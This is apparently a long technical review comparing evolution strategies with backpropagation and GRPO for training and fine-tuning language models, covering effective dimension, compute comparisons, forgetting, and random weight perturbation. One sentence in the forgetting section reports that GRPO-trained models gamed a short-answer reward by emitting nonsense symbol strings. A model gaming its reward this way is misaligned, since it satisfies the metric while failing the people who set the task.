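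All these bounds apply to the hardest function in a class. Such functions spread the information about the optimum evenly over all d dimensions, so a search can't do well by getting only a few coordinates right.

### The cost of complexity in organisms

Ronald Fisher described a similar difficulty for natural selection in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). In his geometric model, an organism is a point in a space with one dimension per trait, and its fitness falls as its distance z from an optimum grows, as in the sphere function. A mutation is a step of length r in a random direction. With n traits, the step's component toward the optimum has a standard deviation of r/√n, and the mutation is beneficial only if this component exceeds about r²/(2z). A mutation a tenth as long as the distance to the optimum is beneficial about 31 percent of the time with 100 traits, 6 percent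 with 1,000, and 3 times in 10 million with 10,000.

H. Allen Orr (2000) calculated the resulting speed of evolution in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*. A new mutation with a small advantage s usually dies out by chance while it is still rare, and spreads through the population with a probability of about 2s. If it spreads, it raises log fitness by about s, so its expected contribution is proportional to s². The typical advantage shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, so s² shrinks as 1/n. The share of mutations that are beneficial also shrinks, so for mutations of a given size, the rate of adaptation falls at least as fast as 1/n.

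The dimension in Fisher's model is the number of traits, not the number of DNA bases, and the model assumes that every mutation affects all the traits. In *Pleiotropic Scaling of Gene Effects and the 'Cost of Complexity'*, Wagner, Kenney-Hunt and colleagues (2008) studied 70 skeletal traits in mice and found that most of the genetic regions they identified affected only a small subset of them. A mutation that affects few traits is a step in a space with few dimensions, so complexity probably slows adaptation less in real organisms than Fisher's model implies. Orr had already suggested that one could define an effective number of dimensions for an adapting species.

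### Effective dimension in language models

For an evolution strategy, the ratio tr Q/λ is a natural effective dimension. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) used this ratio to analyze their new method, MeZO, which fine-tuned models with up to 66 billion parameters using two evaluations per step. They proved that MeZO's slowdown relative to stochastic gradient descent is proportional to the effective dimension instead of d if the curvature around the current weights is concentrated in a few directions. Their evidence for this condition came from measurements on smaller networks.

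Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, hypothesize that the number of strongly curved directions does not grow in proportion to a model's size. They illustrate this with a toy objective with 128 parameters. The curvature is 1 in 16 directions and 0.05 in the other 112. The trace, which is the sum of these curvatures, is 21.6, so the effective dimension is 21.6 instead of 128.

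With billions of parameters, even very slight curvature adds up. If 100 directions had a curvature of 1 and 7 billion others had a curvature of one millionth, the trace would be 7,100, nearly all of it from the almost flat directions. Having only a few steep directions is therefore not enough to make the effective dimension small.

Fine-tuning experiments by Liang and colleagues provide indirect evidence about these directions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 grade-school math problems, keeping the settings fixed. The training reward rose quickly and then declined, both with an evolution strategy and with GRPO. The toy objective produces the same rise and decline, because the 16 steep directions give quick gains while noise slowly builds up along the other 112. This fits their hypothesis and suggests that the remaining directions in the real model are slightly curved, since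 drifting along perfectly flat ones would not lower the reward.

In models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the researchers found that even small populations included perturbations that improved the reward. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), a summary from the company where two of them work, presents the lower effective dimension of larger models as a finding. The evidence for this is less direct than the summary suggests, because the researchers did not measure the full set of curvatures.

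Directions that are flat for one task can also matter for another. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* reports results for a model trained on four tasks in sequence and tested on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark not used in training. Its score fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3 percent with GRPO. The sideways drift is a plausible cause of the drop, because random changes to the weights reduced performance on such tests in much the same way.

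### Explanations that do not start from curvature

In *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) study changes in the model's outputs instead of its weights. For small updates, training on one example changes the output for another by an amount that depends on the inner products of the two examples' output gradients. A zeroth-order method with P random perturbations uses only each gradient's components along those perturbations. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, such random projections approximately preserve inner products, with an error that shrinks as P grows and doesn't depend on the dimension d. The error does depend on the number of outputs, because the approximation has to hold for every pair of output gradients.

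One test used a network with 29,624 parameters that recognizes handwritten digits. With 125 perturbations, the estimated inner products for a 4 and a 9 had a relative error of about 34 percent. The estimate was still much worse for a 0 and a 1, which look less alike. That would make sense if the true inner products for dissimilar images are close to zero, since the same absolute error is then a larger relative error.

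The analysis helps explain why an update almost perpendicular to the gradient can still change the outputs usefully. To first order, a single output responds to movement along only one of the d directions, so nearly all the sideways movement leaves it unchanged. But Li and colleagues assume a learning rate small enough to ignore terms that depend on the squared length of the update, and this squared length grows in proportion to d/P. A high dimension can therefore still slow the search by forcing a smaller learning rate, unless the total curvature is low, so I would treat their result as adding to the curvature explanation rather than replacing it.

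Sarkar and colleagues address a different problem, which is whether the update would point along the gradient even with unlimited samples. Consider the objective

f(x) = x₁ + ½x₁(x₂² + … + x_d²).

At the origin, the objective's slope in x₁ is 1, but the smoothed objective's slope is 1 + σ²(d − 1)/2. The error vanishes as d grows if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d, which is the condition the theorem requires. If σ shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, the error approaches a constant, and if σ shrinks more slowly, the error grows without limit. The general theorem also assumes that the objective is smooth near the current parameters and grows no faster than a polynomial elsewhere, and that the lengths of the parameter vector and the gradient stay bounded as d grows.

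They extend the theorem to EGGROLL, their method for making large populations practical. EGGROLL perturbs each weight matrix by a product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the simplest version needs 8,192 random numbers per perturbation instead of 16.8 million. The expected update still approaches the gradient as d grows, if σ shrinks fast enough and the curvature changes slowly enough from point to point.

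These theorems describe an average over infinitely many perturbations, so they can't explain why 30 perturbations are enough. In the Sudoku experiments of Dailey and colleagues, σ was far larger than 1/√d. The theorems give little reason to expect a nearly unbiased gradient there, although a result about a limit can't settle the question for a single model.

### Why the parent improves when every copy is worse

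The curvature formula also explains how the parent in those experiments could improve while almost every copy scored worse. Curvature lowers a copy's score by an average of (σ²/2) tr Q, while the sideways noise in the parent's update lowers the parent's score by only (α²/2N) tr Q. With σ = 0.001, α = 0.0005 and N = 30, the parent's loss is 1/120 of a typical copy's. The update can therefore use the copies' relative scores to improve the parent while avoiding nearly all of their loss.

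The linear model of Dailey and colleagues also explains why progress was slower when the parent followed only the best of the 30 copies. They had shortened that copy's perturbation to the length of an ordinary update. The best of 30 perturbations has an expected component of about 2.04 along the gradient, and shortening the perturbation reduces this to 2.04α/√30, or 0.37α, compared with α for the weighted average.

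They also saw the parent improve while its copies did worse than it, both on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, and in a 60,000-parameter network they trained from scratch to recognize digits. At the start of each run, many copies beat the parent. In the language models, perturbations initially had little effect on the average score, but by the 100th update larger perturbations consistently lowered it.

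The size of that drop gives a rough lower limit on the number of curved directions. Another measure of effective dimension is (tr Q)²/tr(Q²), which equals r if r directions share the same curvature and the rest are flat. If the copies' average score is k standard deviations below the parent's, the quadratic model implies that this measure is at least 2k², or at least 50 for a gap of 5 standard deviations. So a "low-dimensional" problem can have many more than three or four curved directions.

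Dailey and colleagues also found that the improvement per update stopped growing at about 30 copies. This does not establish a general threshold, because they kept the step size α fixed as they changed the population. At that step size, 30 copies were enough to make the curvature loss small. By their formula, a larger population would allow larger steps and more progress per update.

### What small populations need

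Even if the effective dimension is low, a small population can fail because its scores are uninformative. When the reward only counts correct answers, both members of an antithetic pair may get the same score, and the pair then contributes nothing. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* recommends measuring the fraction q of tied pairs before training and using at least log 0.05/log q pairs, which gives a 95 percent chance that at least one pair has different scores. This requires 5 pairs if half of them tie and 299 if 99 percent tie.

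*Hyper-ES* (2026) goes further and argues that applying an evolution strategy directly to all the weights of a large language model becomes ineffective and unstable. Qiu and colleagues' results count against the claim of ineffectiveness, at least as a general rule. The declining rewards and the loss of general knowledge make the concern about instability more credible.

Nearly all the evidence that small populations work comes from pretrained models. Pretraining supplies most of the abilities a new task needs, and many useful adjustments lie close to the pretrained weights. Even then, Malladi and colleagues found that MeZO depended on prompts that phrase the task as ordinary text to complete, as in pretraining. The derivation of signal and noise doesn't require pretraining, but it doesn't guarantee that a randomly initialized language model has a low effective dimension.

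Dailey and colleagues trained their digit network from scratch with only 16 copies per update, but it is tiny by comparison and its task is easy. Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining a language model with an evolution strategy required large populations, and concluded that methods with only two evaluations per update are unsuitable for pretraining. Their runs used up to 1,048,576 copies per update.

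## At equal compute, how do evolution and backpropagation compare at training networks?

On a standard test of recognizing handwritten digits, an evolution strategy used over 3,000 times as much computation as backpropagation and was still less accurate. When the two methods fine-tune a language model to earn a reward, they reach similar accuracy with much closer amounts of computation, and the evolution strategy sometimes does better. The gap narrows mainly because this fine-tuning is reinforcement learning, where backpropagation has to estimate the gradient from scores, as an evolution strategy does. In supervised learning, such as digit recognition, every example comes with the right answer, so backpropagation can compute the exact gradient of the loss on each batch.

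### Passes, hours and memory

Counting a gradient as three forward passes is a reasonable way to compare computation, but the time a forward pass takes depends on how well it suits the hardware. A graphics processor (GPU) is fastest when it loads a weight from memory once and applies it to many inputs. In a plain evolution strategy, every copy of the network has its own weights, so if each copy handles only one input, the GPU spends most of its time fetching weights. Qiu and colleagues scored each copy on many problems, which made better use of the GPU but limited how many copies they could try.

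EGGROLL, the method of Sarkar and colleagues, lets every copy work on a different problem at nearly full speed. With the two thin matrices A and B that make up a perturbation of size σ, a layer with weights M and input u computes

uMᵀ + σ(uB)Aᵀ.

The first term uses the same matrix for every copy, so the GPU can process the copies together, and the second term adds little work. Sarkar and colleagues report training at up to 91 percent of the speed of simply running the model, and about a hundredfold speedup over a plain evolution strategy for large populations.

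Evolution strategies have a more consistent advantage in memory. Backpropagation has to store intermediate results, and Adam also keeps two running averages for every weight. An evolution strategy needs little more memory than running the model does, and it can use the spare memory to generate more answers at once. It therefore tends to look better at equal GPU-hours than at equal numbers of operations.

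### When backpropagation has an exact gradient

In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) trained a network with 3.3 million weights on the MNIST handwritten digits. For each update, backpropagation computed the exact gradient on a batch of 50 images, while the evolution strategy estimated it by scoring 10,000 perturbed copies of the network. After 2,000 updates, accuracy was 98.69 percent with backpropagation and 96.99 percent with the evolution strategy.

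The evolution strategy had evaluated 20 million copies by then. Backpropagation had computed 2,000 gradients, equivalent to 6,000 forward passes over a batch, so the evolution strategy used about 3,300 times as much computation. This ratio applies only to this experiment, because a smaller population taking smaller steps might have been more efficient.

The estimated gradients had a 3.9 percent correlation with the exact ones. The formula √(N/(N + d)) from the previous section predicts 5.5 percent for 10,000 independent perturbations and 3.9 percent for 5,000. If the 10,000 perturbations came in antithetic pairs, there would be 5,000 independent directions.

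To test whether the poor correlation explained the lower accuracy, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to exact gradients until the correlation fell to the same level. Training with these noisy gradients produced almost the same learning curve as the evolution strategy, including its small fluctuations. The evolution strategy therefore behaved like very noisy gradient descent, and most of its computation went into reducing that noise.

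Exact gradients from two batches correlate at 39 percent because the batches contain different images. According to the same formula, an evolution strategy would need about 590,000 independent perturbations per update to correlate that well with the gradient of its own batch. Zhang and colleagues reached 99 percent accuracy after improving their method, but did not suggest replacing gradient descent in supervised learning.

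Pretraining a language model is also supervised learning, since the text supplies the right next character or word. Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to train a small recurrent network, which reads text one character at a time and carries a summary forward. It had 8-bit integer weights, and its only nonlinearity came from clipping numbers that grew too large. With 1,048,576 copies of the network per update, it reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer with the same number and width of layers, trained by backpropagation, reached 3.58. Both methods used 16 text sequences per update.

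The evolution strategy did better at equal data, but it used far more computation. Even if each copy read only one sequence, the evolution strategy made about a million forward passes per update. The transformer needed the equivalent of 48, three for each of its 16 sequences, so the ratio is at least 22,000. The evolution strategy used only about 180 times as many GPU-hours, probably because 8-bit arithmetic is fast and the large population kept the GPU busy.

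The models also differed in architecture and number format, and Sarkar and colleagues describe the transformer's optimizer as SGD. If they mean plain SGD, the baseline is weak, because transformers usually train much better with Adam. Both losses are also high compared with gzip, a file compressor that compresses Wikipedia text to about 2.9 bits per byte, so the experiment probably covers a very early stage of learning language.

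A test at equal compute would give the transformer 180 times as many GPU-hours, which could be used to train a larger model or to train on more text. None of the experiments discussed here trains the same language model from scratch with both methods at equal compute. The EGGROLL experiment does show that an evolution strategy can keep using extra computation to lower the loss when the amount of data per update is fixed. It also trained a network that ordinary backpropagation could not have trained directly, because rounding to integers leaves no useful derivatives.

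### When both methods start from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from something backpropagation cannot differentiate, such as a game or a program that checks answers. In a policy gradient method, the network chooses actions at random according to the probabilities it assigns them, and the method records the total reward. It then uses backpropagation to make the chosen actions more likely if the reward was higher than expected, and less likely if it was lower. Backpropagation computes exactly how to make an action more likely, but the total reward does not show which actions produced it.

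Salimans and colleagues argue that this problem grows with the length of an episode. A policy gradient adds up one random term per action, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to the number of actions. An evolution strategy draws one perturbation for the whole episode, and its variance does not depend on the episode's length. But its noise grows with the number of weights, so this argument applies mainly when episodes are long and the effective dimension is low. Policy gradient methods can reduce noise by giving less weight to later rewards or by training a second network to predict rewards, though both can bias the estimate.

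Their experiments fit this account. On most Atari games, the evolution strategy matched A3C's final performance with 3 to 10 times as much data, but only about 1 to 3 times as much computation. On simulated robots, it matched another policy gradient method, TRPO, with at most 10 times as much data. It also found ways of walking, such as sideways and backward, that Salimans and colleagues never saw from TRPO.

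Even simpler searches did well around the same time. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such et al., 2017) trained networks with about 4 million weights using a genetic algorithm with mutation alone, and the results were competitive with reinforcement learning. *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (Mania, Guy and Recht, 2018) matched the best data efficiency on simulated robots with a random search that used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competing methods. But the random search trained only linear controllers, with no hidden layers, and benchmarks that a linear controller can solve are weak evidence about how well a method trains large networks.

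### Fine-tuning language models

Qiu and colleagues provide much stronger evidence about size, because they trained every weight in seven language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. All three methods evaluated the same number of answers, but GRPO and PPO used more computation because they also had to backpropagate.

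Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two models in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, using the same evolution strategy code but a different GRPO implementation. Both groups trained on 200 examples.

| Model | Experiment | Evolution strategy (%) | GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
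| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

GRPO's accuracy differs between the two groups by 42 points on one model and 23 on the other. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Abdi and colleagues report peak accuracy on validation problems, but this seems unlikely to explain such large gaps. Qiu and colleagues tuned GRPO separately for each model but tried only four combinations of settings, so the large advantage they found for the evolution strategy may come mostly from a weak GRPO baseline. On three sets of math problems, Abdi and colleagues found the two methods within about 4 points of each other, with GRPO usually ahead.

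*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* compares the methods on a newer model, Qwen3-4B, and reports these accuracies in percent:

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategy, 100 updates | Evolution strategy, 300 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Math | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

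With 300 updates, the evolution strategy is more accurate than GRPO on all four tasks. But 100 updates took 3.7 times as many operations as GRPO, so 300 take about 11 times as many. More computation might not have helped GRPO much at these settings, because its training reward had leveled off. Still, the table doesn't show that the evolution strategy reaches higher accuracy at equal compute.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, matched the number of operations between an evolution strategy and GRPO. They gave the evolution strategy 32 perturbations per update and GRPO 8 answers per problem, which is consistent with counting each GRPO answer as about four forward passes. They trained three models on grade-school math and a fourth on harder problems. GRPO gained more on Pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single answer.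 The evolution strategy did better on average on Pass@16 and Pass@32, which count a problem as solved if any of 16 or 32 answers is right.

GRPO often improved single answers but reduced variety. After training on grade-school math, its models did worse than the untrained ones on both Pass@16 and Pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Ba and colleagues link this to a loss of entropy, meaning the model concentrates its probability on fewer answers. In the training run they tracked, entropy fell substantially with GRPO but changed little with the evolution strategy.

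They also offer a theoretical explanation based on differences between the perturbed copies. Suppose one copy solves a problem 90 percent of the time and another 10 percent. If each answers once, the chance that at least one answer is correct is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 91 percent. For two answers from a single model that is right half the time, the chance is only 75 percent. But users get the updated parent rather than the population, and the proof covers the parent only if the update preserves enough of the population's advantage. The measured Pass@K scores are therefore better evidence than the proof.

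Evolution strategies can outperform backpropagation when both run for the same time on the same hardware. Sarkar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with a single GPU. EGGROLL, an evolution strategy, reached 35 percent accuracy, while GRPO, which uses backpropagation, reached 23 percent. EGGROLL made 618 updates with 1,024 answers each, or about 633,000 answers. GRPO made 915 updates with 64 answers each, or about 59,000, so EGGROLL generated about 11 times as many. If a GRPO answer takes about four forward passes and the answers are equally long, EGGROLL also performed about 2.7 times as many operations in the same time.

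EGGROLL also beat GRPO at training a 7-billion-parameter model on grade-school math, generating about 24 times as many answers on the same eight GPUs. A 14-billion-parameter model was too large to train with GRPO in the available memory, but EGGROLL raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 13 to 30 percent.

The choice of model contributed to these results. Sarkar and colleagues used RWKV, a recurrent model whose memory use does not grow with the length of the text, as a transformer's does because it stores information about every earlier token. This leaves room for a very large population. When they fine-tuned Qwen transformers, EGGROLL performed only about as well as GRPO. These experiments give no clear reason to expect higher single-answer accuracy from an evolution strategy for a transformer that fits in memory with either method.

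### Similar accuracy from different weights

Models with similar accuracy can have very different weights. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* trained a model on the four tasks in sequence, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO. By the end, the evolution strategy had moved the weights a distance of 173, compared with 1.84 for GRPO. After every task, the evolution strategy's distance was between 87 and 107 times GRPO's. About 88 percent of the weights barely changed with GRPO, compared with 2 to 4 percent with the evolution strategy.

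The two changes were also nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.0001. Random drift makes up nearly all of the evolution strategy's movement, which explains most of this but not all. If the evolution strategy had made the same useful change as GRPO and then added drift, the cosine after the first task would have been about 1/87, or 0.01. The measured value means the evolution strategy moved only about 0.01 units in GRPO's direction, while GRPO moved 1.0. Either the two methods found mostly different changes that work, or much of GRPO's movement was also irrelevant to the task.

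The two solutions are far apart, but no barrier of poor performance separates them. Averaging their weights in different proportions produced networks that performed about as well as the trained models, and sometimes better. This makes sense if most of the difference between the solutions lies in directions that hardly affect these tasks.

### Does an evolution strategy make models forget?

Abdi and colleagues found substantial forgetting when they used the evolution strategy to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and tested it on HellaSwag, a benchmark about completing descriptions of everyday situations. Countdown accuracy leveled off after about 200 updates, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10 percent below its best. The HellaSwag score stayed stable with GRPO. The evolution strategy's weight changes were about 1,000 times larger than GRPO's, and Abdi and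 colleagues attribute the forgetting to the size of the changes and the number of weights affected.

Ba and colleagues reject the inference that large weight changes imply forgetting. They report that only a small subset of the larger changes contributes to the gains on the trained task, and that other abilities largely survive with suitable settings. They think overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier experiments.

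Overfitting probably does not fully explain the forgetting. Random changes to the weights cannot overfit, yet they also lower scores on general tests, so drift alone can cause forgetting if it goes far enough. The direction of the drift also matters. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, moving equally far in GRPO's direction did more damage.

The findings of Ba and colleagues and Abdi and colleagues may still be compatible. Drift increases with more updates and smaller populations, and Abdi and colleagues used only 30 copies and continued long after accuracy on the new task had stopped improving. In the sequence of four tasks, 300 updates per task clearly damaged performance on earlier tasks, while 100 did much less harm. Even with 100 updates, average Countdown accuracy over three runs fell from about 75 percent before the last two tasks to 65 percent after them, with large differences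 between runs. With GRPO, it stayed at about 70 percent.

The evolution strategy did worse on only some of the general tests. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 79.7 to 81.9 percent over the four tasks, while GRPO's fell to 78.4. In an earlier experiment, Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for giving short answers. The evolution strategy achieved about the same reward as GRPO with roughly half as much change in the model's output probabilities. GRPO also sometimes cheated by producing short strings of nonsense symbols, which the evolution strategy did not do. But this experiment used only two training prompts and eight test prompts, so it is weak evidence about how much a model forgets in ordinary fine-tuning.

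A more direct test would be to train some models on 200 examples and others on many thousands, with the same population size, step size and number of updates. The random drift would be about equally large in both cases, so if overfitting causes the forgetting, the larger training set should prevent most of it.

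## How far does random guessing get?

Random guessing ignores earlier results, so it is a natural baseline for measuring what evolution strategies and backpropagation add. If a fraction p of all weight settings solves a task, guessing takes 1/p tries on average, and finding a solution amounts to −log₂ p bits of selection. Guessing is practical for a small network if one setting in a million works, which is about 20 bits. At 1,000 bits, it would take about 10³⁰¹ tries, more than any computer could ever complete.

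Random guessing has sometimes been faster than other methods. Gan and Isola recount in *Neural Thickets* (2026) that Jürgen Schmidhuber, Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio tried it in 2001 on benchmark problems for recurrent networks and solved some of them. The three concluded that those benchmarks were too easy to test difficult skills, and did not recommend guessing as a way to learn.

### The volume of a solution

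A single artificial neuron can show what random guessing finds. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero and 0 otherwise. The guesser draws w₁, w₂ and b uniformly between −1 and 1. A function's volume is the share of settings that compute it. "Always output 1" has a volume of 13/48, OR has 2/48, AND has 1/48, and exclusive-or has zero because no setting computes it.

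Now suppose the training data map (0, 0) to 0 and (1, 1) to 1. Four functions fit: AND, OR, "copy the first input" and "copy the second input". The two copy functions also have volumes of 2/48 each, so p is 7/48 and the guesser needs about seven tries. It finds AND one time in seven and each of the others two times in seven.

The guess and check procedure draws random networks until one fits all the training data. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) notes that this is equivalent to sampling from a Bayesian posterior whose prior is the distribution from which the weights are drawn.

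In larger networks, volumes differ by orders of magnitude and tend to be largest for simple functions. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, explain why this matters for generalization. If a random network computes the right function with probability p, guess and check tries at most about 1/p functions before it stops, so it in effect chooses from a class of that size. The number of training examples it needs then grows with log(1/p), not with the number of weights. For p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, by the standard bound, about 7,000 examples are enough for 90 percent accuracy with 95 percent confidence. In practice, guessing would never find that solution, even with enough examples to identify a good one, so how quickly a method finds a solution is a separate question from which solution it finds.

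### Does gradient descent choose by volume?

Gradient descent is plainly faster than guessing, but it is less clear whether it finds different solutions. If it were a volume sampler like the guesser, its probability of reaching each function that fits the data would be proportional to that function's volume.

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) compared how often two variants of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) found particular functions on a small network with an estimate of how often uniform sampling would find them. The probabilities were close. Chris Mingard and colleagues argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like a Bayesian sampler more generally. Peleg and Hein, in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), object that the approximation Mingard's group used requires infinitely wide networks,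 so it does not apply to practical ones.

Chiang and colleagues ran guess and check on small image tasks with two classes. They found that guessed networks and SGD-trained networks with the same normalized loss had similar test accuracy. They proposed the volume hypothesis, the idea that among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well take up much more space than those that generalize poorly. On this view, the network's architecture accounts for most of its generalization and SGD for little.

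Peleg and Hein traced much of this agreement to the starting weights. They used each method to collect 2,000 networks that correctly classified 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in the original experiments, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guessing. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent. Large starting weights make a network's predictions very confident, so its loss is nearly zero as soon as it classifies every training image correctly. The gradients then become tiny, and SGD stops improving the network. Guessing is unaffected because rescaling a layer of these networks does not change their classifications.

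Peleg and Hein also varied the networks' width and depth. Extra width improved the networks that SGD found but hardly changed the guessed ones, so that benefit came from SGD. Extra depth hurt both about equally, so they attribute that effect to the architecture.

The experiment covered very few images because guessing quickly becomes impractical as the number of images grows. Random labels match 16 two-class examples about once in 65,536 tries. For 600 examples in ten classes, the chance is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, equivalent to guessing about 2,000 bits correctly. Networks that favor simple functions should match the correct labels more often than random labels do, but still far too rarely for guessing to work.

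Pakman and colleagues therefore estimated volumes with the Wang–Landau algorithm instead of random guessing. The algorithm moves through weight space by flipping a few weights at a time, and it keeps an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It favors moves toward combinations with low estimates, and each visit to a combination raises its estimate. When it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates show their relative volumes, even for combinations too rare to find by guessing.

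Pakman and colleagues applied this to networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1, and to training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images. SGD's advantage in test accuracy over a typical network that fits the training data generally shrank as the training set grew. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who used larger training sets and often found that typical solutions generalized as well as SGD's or better. But Pakman and colleagues' networks were small and had unusual weights, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in ordinary large networks.

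Guessing isn't a practical method, even if the volume hypothesis is true. SGD fitted the 16 images from almost every starting point, using 480 small updates. On 600 images, SGD would still find a solution quickly, while guessing would not find one in any practical amount of time, even if its eventual solutions were just as good.

### Guessing around a pretrained model

Random guessing is far more likely to succeed if it starts from a pretrained language model. Gan and Isola added random noise to every weight in 500 copies of each Qwen2.5 model they tested, then measured what fraction of the copies did at least as well as the original. On grade-school math, the fraction rose from 0 percent for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 64 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. On Countdown, it rose from 8 to 60 percent. Matching the original is a low bar, but copies that beat it by a fixed margin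 also became more common as model size increased.

Gan and Isola call such a neighborhood a thicket of experts. The copies are mostly specialists, since a copy that improves on one task often gets worse at others. In small models, good copies are so rare that random guessing is unlikely to find one.

Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 perturbed copies and scores each on 200 training problems. It keeps the best 50, which is 6.6 bits of selection, and lets them vote on each new problem. The copies never exchange information and no copy builds on another. Gan and Isola report these accuracies on Countdown, in percent:

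| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy | RandOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.7 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 44.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 35.3 | 32.6 | 55.6 | 58.4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 |

RandOpt scores highest on the three larger models, but it votes over 50 answers to each problem, while the other methods answer once. When the others also voted over 50 answers, all three methods reached about 79 percent on the 7-billion-parameter model. Gan and Isola describe the training compute as equal, but under the settings they list, PPO uses only about half as many operations as RandOpt.

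Some of the gains are also superficial. Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points of a 3-billion-parameter model's improvement on grade-school math came from putting the answer in the required format, and 12.3 came from solving problems that the original model got wrong. A large part of GRPO's improvement also came from formatting.

### Are the experts really in the weights?

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained nearly the same gains without changing any weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before choosing the next one. For each ensemble member, they drew one random number per token and added it to that token's score at every step of every problem, so one member might slightly favor the word "so" throughout. They then selected the best 50 of 5,000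 members and took a vote, as RandOpt does.

In 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable. The random biases did significantly better in three of the others and significantly worse in three. Dufour and colleagues also tested voting alone, using 50 ordinary random answers from the original model with no selection. The accuracies on Countdown, in percent, were:

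| Model | One answer | Random weights | Random output biases | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5 | 33.2 | 40.4 | 24.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 56.1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |

Voting accounts for essentially the whole gain on the two larger models. Selection still helps the smallest model, whose ordinary answers are too unreliable for voting to correct.

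The selected copies were also less expert than they seemed. With OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, the best single copy improved by 11 points on the problems used to select it but by only 2.4 points on new ones. Luck could produce most of that difference. On 200 problems, an accuracy of about two thirds has a standard error of 3.3 points, so the luckiest of a thousand equally good models with independent errors would score about 11 points too high. In a separate test by Dufour and colleagues, selected copies averaged 69.7 percent on new problems and unselected copies averaged 69.4 percent. Most of the 6.6 bits of selection therefore went into fitting the 200 problems.

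*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, by Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), supports the same conclusion. With 1,000 guesses, the best single copy of a 3-billion-parameter model solved 18.9 percent of Countdown problems, compared with 15.5 percent for the original. A vote among the best 20 copies solved 50.1 percent.

They also tried Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose the next candidate. With 200 evaluations, it found a copy that solved 19.7 percent, slightly more than guessing achieved with five times as many evaluations, though results varied by several points between runs. On harder math problems, it chose copies that scored highest on the selection problems but did worse than the original model on new ones, because a more powerful search also fits the noise in its scores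 more closely.

These results undermine the claim that RandOpt's accuracy comes from experts hidden in the weights, but they do not rule out such experts. Cendra and colleagues found one copy that solved 34.5 percent of Countdown problems, though they could not find another like it. Dufour and colleagues also tested language models only up to 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola found the densest neighborhoods at 32 billion.

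### The search pretraining has already done

Both sides' results suggest that the pretrained model had the abilities from the start. If a vote among a frozen model's own answers works as well as 5,000 changes to its weights, the model could already produce the right answers, but not reliably. Without pretraining, RandOpt's accuracy stayed near zero at every model size.

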